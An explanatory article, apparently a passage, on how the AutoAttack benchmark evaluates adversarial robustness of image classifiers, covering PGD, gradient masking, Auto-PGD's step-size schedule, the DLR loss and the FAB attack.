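# AutoAttack: how the standard adversarial robustness test works, what it costs to run, and what it assumes the attacker knows

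## What does AutoAttack measure, and why was a standard test needed?

AutoAttack is a program that tests image classifiers by running four attacks with fixed settings. Each attack searches for a small change to an image that makes the classifier answer wrongly, and the score is the share of test images on which every attack fails. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it to check defences, which are methods of building or training classifiers that are meant to resist such changes. It became the usual check. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack for its scores (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*).

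### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) added faint noise to a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. GoogLeNet had classified the original as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It classified the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a review for radiologists that reprints the image. The noise is invisible to a person. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that it changes the 32-bit numbers that enter the network but is too small to change the 8-bit version of the picture.

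Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an image can mislead a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can change each number by up to ε can raise the score by increasing the numbers with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. If every number changes by ε, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so with ε at 8/255 the score moves by about 96 times the average weight size, although each input moves by only about 3% of its range. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.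 Others have since proposed different explanations, and the question remains open.

### The threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust has no definite meaning without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defence's claims.

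AutoAttack assumes that the attacker wants any wrong answer and has the whole model, including its weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. Attacks that use gradients are called white-box attacks. One of AutoAttack's four attacks is a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs.

What the attacker may change depends on a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of an alteration, and on a limit, epsilon (ε). Two norms matter here:

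- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input number. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the customary limit is 8/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may move every one of these values up or down by at most 8.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: square all the changes, add them, take the root. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 models at an l2 limit of 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could spend that whole allowance on moving one value halfway across its range, or spread it over all 3,072 values at a little over two steps of 255 each.

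Epsilon has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. At an l-infinity limit of 0.5 on the rescaled values, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Real attackers need not stay within a norm limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited, but defend it as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

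### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every permitted alteration. The two can differ greatly. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

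Evaluators can't check every permitted alteration to an image, so they run attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. In practice, "robust accuracy" means this count. It is an upper bound on the true figure, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, warn that the bound may be "arbitrarily loose". Some methods can prove a lower bound, but Mosbach and colleagues found that these methods couldn't handle large datasets and that the bounds were usually too low to be useful unless the network had been trained to improve them.

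Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalise the problem in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. Let L be a model's average loss (a numerical measure of its error) when each input is replaced by the worst one within ε, and let L̂ be the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack finds. L̂ is never larger than L. They call the gap L − L̂ the model's obscurity to that attack. An ordinary test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary error, which improves with more test images, but L̂ is biased towards making the model look more robust than it is, and more images do not correct that. A defence can therefore raise its score either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for the chosen attack to find. PixelDefend, a defence from 2017, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original style of evaluation, but Uesato and colleagues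 reduced it to below 10% with a stronger attack.

### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations before AutoAttack relied on projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. For an l-infinity limit it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image x.
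2. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: clip any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range for pixels.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations.

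In symbols, with y the correct class and Proj the clipping of step 4,

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ).

For the l2 norm, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length one instead of the gradient's sign. A single step of size ε from the original image, using the sign, is the older fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda image.

Anyone running PGD has to choose the step size, the loss, and the number of iterations and restarts from new random points. These choices affect the score even on a sound model. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples that PGD generated during training, a defence called adversarial training. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points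 on a few images and found that it reached nearly the same loss each time. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

The conjecture has some support for adversarially trained networks. It can fail badly for other networks, as Mosbach and colleagues showed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They tested Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, two training methods that need little compute and regularise the logits (the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities). All figures below use ε = 76.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

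| Model | Clean accuracy | Step 2.55, 40 iterations, 1 restart | Step 50, 200 iterations, 1 restart | Step 50, 200 iterations, 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean Logit Pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit Squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Under the default attack settings, shown in the first column of attack results, Logit Squeezing appears to protect seven images in ten. The attacks in the last column took up to two million gradient steps per image and left almost no protection. Adding a different kind of attack didn't reliably reveal this weakness, since one run of an attack that estimates gradients from outputs alone still left Logit Squeezing at 54.1%.

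The choice of loss can mislead in a similar way. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is nearly zero, and the computer's limited precision may round it to exactly zero. If that happens, PGD has no direction to follow, and more iterations don't help.

### Gradient masking and the broken defences

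Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial inputs but its gradients are useless for finding them. It can arise by design or by accident. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes. A defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed on one run is a poor guide to the next. Or it may chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

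Some attack results suggest that a defense is masking gradients. One warning sign is a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, since more steps should never make an attack weaker. Another is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has and more. Other signs are random sampling that finds adversarial examples a gradient attack missed, and any attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input.

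Many evaluations of defences before 2020 missed such things. In an early case, defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness*, wrote new attacks that succeeded every time. Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Under the threat models chosen by the defences' inventors, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. The nine also included the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, whose claims held. In the same year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced another published defence to 0.6% accuracy.

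### The 2019 guidelines

Carlini and colleagues, several of whom had broken earlier defenses, responded with a long list of recommendations. They asked authors to state a precise threat model, publish code and trained models, and report clean accuracy beside robust accuracy. They recommended running different kinds of attack, including one that uses no gradients and one that uses only the predicted label, and counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. They also advised authors to plot accuracy against epsilon and check that accuracy falls to zero, to double the number of iterations and confirm that the score does not change, and to try several step sizes and random starting points (ten or more had worked well in earlier studies).

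"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" recommends, above all, adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. It says that running existing attacks on default settings is not enough, because people tuned those settings on older defences. It also warns readers not to treat its list of recommendations as a recipe, because the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient".

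This is sound advice, but following it depends almost entirely on judgement. That judgement is usually made by the defence's inventor, who has to try hard to disprove a result they would like to publish. Outside checks were scarce. Carlini and colleagues counted roughly one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten proposing new ones.

### A minimal test

Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. They believed this was because no protocol worked reliably without retuning the attacks for each new defence. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and added that most papers used only PGD or weaker attacks.

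AutoAttack combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two existing attacks that work on different principles. Its settings are the same for every model, so nobody has to tune it. Two laboratories that test the same classifier should therefore get nearly the same score, and a defense's developers cannot pick a weak configuration through carelessness or wishful thinking.

AutoAttack runs a set of attacks on default settings, which seems to be what the guidelines warned against. Croce and Hein make a correspondingly modest claim for it, proposing it as "the minimal test for any new defense" rather than the ultimate attack. A low score refutes a claim of robustness, since every broken image is a proven failure, but a defence with a high score might still fail against an attack built for it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues gave a reason to take that possibility seriously the same year, in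 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They circumvented thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks from their own inventors. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

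## How do the two gradient attacks run without tuning?

AutoAttack's two gradient attacks both run Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size during the run. APGD-CE uses it to increase the cross-entropy loss. Targeted APGD-DLR instead uses it to increase the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed to keep working where cross-entropy fails, and targets one wrong class at a time.

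### The trouble with a fixed step

PGD may run out of iterations before it reaches an adversarial example if its step is too short, and it keeps jumping over them if the step is too long. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) examines a case where the step was too short. On two cybersecurity datasets, PGD was weaker than the one-step fast gradient sign method, which should not happen. With a step of 0.01, ten iterations can change an input value by at most 0.1, however large ε is, while the one-step attack changes it by the full ε. PGD grew stronger as the step grew, and it overtook the one-step attack at steps of 0.05 and above.

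Croce and Hein also criticize PGD because its loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, which makes the number of iterations a poor guide to the strength of an attack. Their other criticism is that PGD proceeds the same way whether or not the loss is still rising.

Before APGD, evaluators usually tuned gradient attacks by hand. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) advises them to tune the step size, the loss and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into moves) with a single restart, then use the remaining compute for more restarts. As a starting point for tuning, it suggests a step size of 0.1, divided by 10 halfway through the run and by 10 again at three quarters.

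### One update of Auto-PGD

APGD first computes the point u to which ordinary PGD would move with the current step size. It then goes only part of the way there and adds some of its previous move, a technique known as momentum:

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α(uₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) ), where α is a weight, set at 0.75, and not the step size.

Suppose the last update raised a pixel value by 4 and PGD would now lower it by 8. APGD lowers it by 6 (three quarters of 8) and adds back 1 (a quarter of 4), so the value falls by 5. The first update has no previous move, so it goes all the way to u. Croce and Hein added momentum so that each step would keep some of the previous step's direction, because the early steps are so large.

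The initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the range each pixel value may occupy, from ε below its original value to ε above it. A step of this size therefore moves every value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range, wherever it started.

APGD starts from a random point in the permitted region, but the random start seems to matter little. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested APGD with and without it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under the l-infinity limit, APGD-CE's success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on three robust models whose gradients were sound. On a fourth model, which masks its gradients, the random start raised the success rate from 64.3% to 65.6%.

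### When Auto-PGD shortens its step

APGD reconsiders the step size only at certain iterations, which Croce and Hein call checkpoints. At a checkpoint it halves the step if either of two rules applies:

- The 75% rule applies if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. In symbols, the number of improving updates between checkpoints wⱼ₋₁ and wⱼ is below ρ(wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁), with ρ = 0.75.
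- The no-progress rule applies if APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The 75% rule alone would miss some failures. Suppose the loss repeats the cycle 1, 2, 3, 4 through a stage of 16 updates. Twelve of the 16 updates raise the loss, which is exactly 75%, so the rule leaves the step size unchanged even though the attack is making no progress. The no-progress rule catches this because the highest loss so far is 4 at both the start and the end of the stage.

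After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. A shorter step confines the search to a small neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point found. In Torchattacks, a widely used library with its own copy of APGD, the return requires no extra gradient computation because the code has already saved the gradient at that point. The library also keeps a separate step size for each image, so images on which the attack is doing well keep a long step while others in the same batch move to shorter ones. It counts an image as broken if the model misclassified any point along the way, even if the model classifies the last point correctly.

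APGD can keep its first step size for the whole run if the loss keeps rising. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a simpler schedule, fixed in advance, that shrinks the step from 2ε to 0 along a cosine curve.

### The checkpoints in a run of 100 iterations

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations N. Checkpoint j falls at pⱼN, rounded up, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

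pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 ).

The first stage takes 22% of the run. Each later stage is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. For N = 100, the stages last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, so the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

The table shows how many updates in each stage must raise the loss for the 75% rule not to halve the step size. The last two columns give the smallest step size APGD could be using, which is the size if it has halved the step at every checkpoint so far. The final column gives this size in pixel levels (0 to 255) for the usual ε of 8/255.

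| Iterations | Improving updates needed | Shortest possible step | In pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 17 of 22 | 2ε | 16 |
| 23–41 | 15 of 19 | ε | 8 |
| 42–57 | 12 of 16 | ε/2 | 4 |
| 58–70 | 10 of 13 | ε/4 | 2 |
| 71–80 | 8 of 10 | ε/8 | 1 |
| 81–87 | 6 of 7 | ε/16 | 0.5 |
| 88–93 | 5 of 6 | ε/32 | 0.25 |
| 94–99 | 5 of 6 | ε/64 | 0.125 |
| 100 | no check | ε/128 | 0.0625 |

APGD explores for the first 22 iterations, taking steps that span the entire permitted region and recording the best point it finds. In the next two stages, up to iteration 57, its steps are at least 4 pixel levels in a band 16 levels wide, so it can still cross a large part of the region. From iteration 58 to 80 it can settle into one neighbourhood, and later stages allow corrections smaller than one pixel level. The checkpoint at iteration 99 affects only one update.

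Croce and Hein made the early stages long because random restarts had helped ordinary PGD so much, which suggested to them that searching the whole region was useful. They made the later stages short so that the attack could refine its step size more often.

The checkpoints scale with N, so the first stage lasts 22 iterations in a run of 100 and 220 in a run of 1,000. Croce and Hein compared APGD with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 test images. With larger budgets the loss rose more slowly and ended higher. They also ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and its loss levelled off early at all of them. At every budget APGD reached a higher loss than PGD did at any of these step sizes, and it almost always gave a lower robust accuracy.

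### Why the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

A well-chosen step is no use if the gradient gives no direction. Let z₁, …, z_K be the logits for K classes, with probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the other pᵢ, and the gradient can be rewritten as

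∇ₓCE = Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ(∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y).

Every term now contains the probability of a wrong class. If the correct class leads every other class by at least m logits, each of these probabilities is at most exp(−m), so the gradient shrinks exponentially as the lead grows.

A model can have a large lead without being any more robust. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer to every image and has the same adversarial examples. But a lead of m becomes cm. The gradient gains a factor of c, while the probabilities in it fall at least as fast as exp(−cm), so the gradient soon shrinks toward zero as c grows.

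In exact arithmetic this would not harm an l-infinity attack, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers usually work in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. When the correct logit leads by about 104, the wrong-class probabilities fall below that and round to zero, so the gradient's sign is zero too. At a lead of only about 17, p_y already rounds to exactly 1. The gradient then loses the term that pushes down the correct logit but keeps the tiny terms that push up the others, so it may point the wrong way. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same two causes, underflow and rounding, and shows how the possible relative error depends on the gap between the two largest logits.

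Croce and Hein had already described the vanishing gradient in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). In the AutoAttack paper, they demonstrated it on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the model's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely lowered the model's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a large enough constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

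APGD's step-size rules can't fix this. The Atzmon model has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. When the attacks used cross-entropy loss, its accuracy was still 78.94% under APGD and under each of six versions of PGD. PGD with a loss computed directly on the logits lowered it to about 40%. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, resisted gradient attacks for a similar reason. Distillation saturates the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, according to the SecML-Torch tutorial *Defeating Zero Gradients*.

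Logits that are too small can also weaken the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) strengthened PGD against one defence by multiplying the logits by 10 before computing the loss. The formula above suggests why this could help. When all the logits are close together, the wrong classes have nearly equal probabilities, so the gradient points towards all of them about equally instead of mainly towards the class closest to overtaking the correct one.

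Cross-entropy has another weakness, unrelated to scale. It rises as the probability of the correct class falls, but the attack succeeds only if another class becomes more probable than the correct one. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of the same image. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival 20.24%, so the attack has failed, with a cross-entropy loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 34.74% and the rival 57.45%, so the attack has succeeded. The loss there is only 1.057, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first image over the second.

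### The difference-of-logits ratio

The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids the mismatch between loss and success. It is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one,

CW = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y,

and it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient does not vanish as the logits grow. It does still change with their scale, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

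DLR divides the same difference by another difference of logits. Let z_π1 ≥ z_π2 ≥ z_π3 ≥ … be the logits in decreasing order. Then

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 ).

Replacing every logit z with cz + b, where c is positive, doesn't change DLR. The constant b cancels in both differences, and the factor c cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. The replacement doesn't change the classifier's decisions either.

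When the model is right, DLR is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest, so it lies between −1 and 0. It is positive when the model is wrong. On Liu and colleagues' two images, DLR is about −0.36 for the failed attack and 0.13 for the successful one, so the successful attack has the higher value, as it should.

If four classes have logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table compares how single-precision arithmetic would treat these logits and the same logits multiplied by 100.

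| | Logits (5, 3, 1, 0) | Logits (500, 300, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.862 | 1 |
| Probability of the second class | 0.117 | exp(−200), about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to 0 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.149 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy gradient, per logit | (−0.138, 0.117, 0.016, 0.006) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| CW loss | −2 | −200 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| DLR gradient, per logit | (−0.125, 0.25, −0.125, 0) | (−0.00125, 0.0025, −0.00125, 0) |

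With the larger logits, cross-entropy gives the attack no usable gradient. The gradient of the DLR loss with respect to each logit is 100 times smaller than before, but each logit is 100 times as sensitive to changes in the pixels. These effects cancel, so the gradient with respect to the image is the same in both columns.

Like CW, DLR pushes the second-largest logit up and the largest down, but its denominator makes it push the third-largest down too. Croce and Hein intended this to steer the attack toward points where the second class is level with the correct one and ahead of the third, which is where the classifier's decision is about to change.

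DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't test a two-class model. If the correct class has the third-largest logit, DLR equals 1 whatever the exact logits, and its gradient is zero. This matters little because the model is already wrong by then. Torchattacks adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when the three largest logits are equal.

Yu and colleagues argue that DLR may weaken the attack because it ignores most of the logits. They instead keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits first, dividing them by the gap between the two largest and multiplying them by a constant chosen to minimise rounding error. They report that this beats cross-entropy, CW and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their result supports the idea behind DLR, that the scale of the logits is the problem, but suggests that DLR may not be the best way to fix it.

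### Aiming at one class at a time

The standard version of AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which tries to raise one particular wrong class t above the correct one:

Targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because the original one fails when the target is the class with the third-highest logit. In the example with logits (5, 3, 1, 0), targeting the third class with the old denominator gives −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 if the logits moved a little, so its gradient is zero. The new denominator is 5 − (1 + 0)/2 = 4.5, which makes the loss −0.89, and this value changes with the logits. Targeted DLR therefore needs at least four classes.

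For each image, the attack makes nine runs of 100 iterations, one for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

Croce and Hein compared these nine runs with untargeted APGD-DLR, started from five random points. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest difference was on a model by Kim and Wang, whose robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better. The comparison slightly favors the targeted attack, since nine runs take more computation than five, but four more untargeted restarts seem unlikely to close a gap of more than 12 points.

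Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared the attacks on newer models. On a robust CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy, a single run of APGD-CE left 70.28% robust accuracy and took 272 seconds. A single run of untargeted APGD-DLR left 68.23% in about the same time. The targeted attack left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Untargeted DLR beat cross-entropy by 0.4 to 4.9 points on all eight networks for which the paper reports both, so its advantage is not confined to models with badly scaled logits.

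Al-Najjar and Jelasity also combined the losses. They initialised the attack with cross-entropy, took a few steps that push the image away from an unlikely class, and then continued with untargeted DLR. On the same network, this left robust accuracy at 67.44% after 275 seconds, within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in about a seventh of the time. Starting with DLR and continuing with cross-entropy did much worse, at 69.55%. Cross-entropy seems useful for finding a promising region, and DLR for crossing the decision boundary.

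AutoAttack still includes a full run of untargeted APGD-CE. Croce and Hein kept it because it is widely used and worked best against randomised defences, whose outputs vary from one run to the next. Against such a defence, an input that is narrowly misclassified on one run may be classified correctly on the next. Maximising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, so the error is more likely to recur.

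### Auto-PGD against six versions of PGD

Croce and Hein also tested whether APGD could replace tuning by hand. They attacked 43 published models trained for l-infinity robustness with APGD, ordinary PGD and PGD plus momentum, running both kinds of PGD at fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts, and they repeated the comparison with each of the three losses. The middle column of the table counts the models on which APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions. The averages are over all the models, and the PGD average is for momentum with a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six.

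| Loss | APGD beats all six | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The average gains are modest, between 0.8 and 1.9 points, and changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW or DLR gains more than changing the algorithm. The number of models on which APGD did best is more impressive, since an evaluator would have to run all six versions on every model to match the best of them. On the l2 models, APGD again did best most often, but the choice of loss made little difference.

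CW and DLR perform similarly on average, but on individual models CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. CW did better on some models, including the Atzmon model.

The results for single models show why the choice of step matters. The next table gives the robust accuracy of six defences under cross-entropy versions of ordinary PGD and APGD, and under the targeted DLR attack. Bold marks the lowest figure among the cross-entropy attacks.

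| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD | Targeted APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" adversarial training | 44.45% | 45.60% | 48.83% | **43.30%** | 41.64% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | **4.39%** | 4.48% | 1.13% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | **57.31%** | 62.03% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | **62.52%** | 69.36% | 37.54% |
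| Sensible adversarial learning | 59.16% | 58.24% | **51.29%** | 54.80% | 35.93% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.63% | 69.10% | **61.03%** | 67.77% | 29.73% |

No fixed step size is best for all six models. A step of 2ε is the worst choice for the first model and the best for the other five, where PGD with that step also beats APGD, by almost 7 points in two cases. Those five models are exceptions, since 2ε did clearly worse than shorter steps on most of the 43 models. With the CW and DLR losses, too, PGD beat APGD by more than a point only on models where 2ε was the best step.

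Croce and Hein suspect that these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely no longer works. PGD with a step of 2ε jumps from one side of the permitted region to the other, which they liken to an "informed random search". APGD starts with the same step but shortens it when the loss fails to rise steadily. Shortening the step is usually sensible, but on these models it probably ends the random search too soon. The last column suggests that the cross-entropy loss was a bigger problem than the step size. The targeted attack had the advantage of nine runs instead of five, but it brought four of the models at least 15 points below the best result from any step size with cross-entropy.

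### What "parameter-free" means

Croce and Hein call APGD parameter-free, as do later papers such as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The term means that users don't have to choose new values for the algorithm's constants when they attack a new model. These constants are the momentum weight of 0.75, the 75% threshold, the first step of 2ε, and the 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 that place the checkpoints. Croce and Hein used the same values for every model, dataset and norm in their experiments, though they acknowledge that users could adjust them.

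The constants do not suit every threat model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) ranks APGD among the best attacks for l-infinity and for l1, a norm that adds up the sizes of all the changes, but the l1 version drops momentum, changes only some of the pixels at each step and uses a different test at its checkpoints. For l-infinity, *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) keeps APGD's step-size rules but computes the direction of each move differently, and the resulting attack outperformed APGD on many robust models.

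The user still has to choose the number of iterations, because APGD uses it to place the checkpoints, although Liu and colleagues list it among the settings that APGD eliminates. The standard version of AutoAttack fixes it at 100, while Torchattacks runs APGD for 10 iterations by default. With only 10, rounding in the code puts a checkpoint after every iteration from the second onward, which removes almost all of the long exploratory stage. Two papers' "APGD" results may therefore come from very different attacks.

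The number of restarts can also vary. *AutoAttack*, the code Croce and Hein (2020) released with their paper, includes a version that uses more compute to run the untargeted attacks with five restarts, and a custom version in which users set the number of restarts. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

Users must also supply a model that returns logits. If the model applies the softmax first, the logits (500, 300, 100, 0) reach the attack as (1, 0, 0, 0). DLR is then −1 and its gradient with respect to the image is zero, which is the vanishing gradient problem that DLR was meant to avoid.

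## What do the other two attacks add, and how are the four combined?

Both APGD attacks follow the gradient of a loss inside the permitted region, so a model that resists one may well resist the other. Croce and Hein therefore added two existing attacks that search in other ways. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses gradients to estimate where the classifier's answer changes, and looks for the nearest such point. Square Attack uses no gradients, but makes random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps the ones that bring the model closer to a mistake.

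### FAB: finding the nearest mistake

APGD accepts any adversarial example within ε of the original image x. FAB, as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* defines it, looks for the smallest change that produces one:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to max_{l≠y} z_l(x + δ) ≥ z_y(x + δ), where x + δ must be a valid image.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so FAB approximates the solution. From the current point xₖ, which is x itself at the start, one iteration runs as follows:

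1. Replace the network with its linear approximation at xₖ. The boundary between the correct class y and a wrong class l becomes a flat surface (a hyperplane) made up of the points v for which z_l(xₖ) − z_y(xₖ) + ⟨∇z_l(xₖ) − ∇z_y(xₖ), v − xₖ⟩ = 0.
2. Choose the wrong class whose hyperplane is nearest. Its distance is |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖, where the lower norm is the sum of absolute values for an l-infinity attack and the ordinary length for an l2 attack.
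3. Project onto that hyperplane twice, once from xₖ and once from the original image x, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Call the two moves δₖ and δ₀.
4. Mix the two results: xₖ₊₁ = Clip( (1 − α)(xₖ + ηδₖ) + α(x + ηδ₀) ).
5. If the model misclassifies xₖ₊₁, record it if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then move a tenth of the way back towards x.

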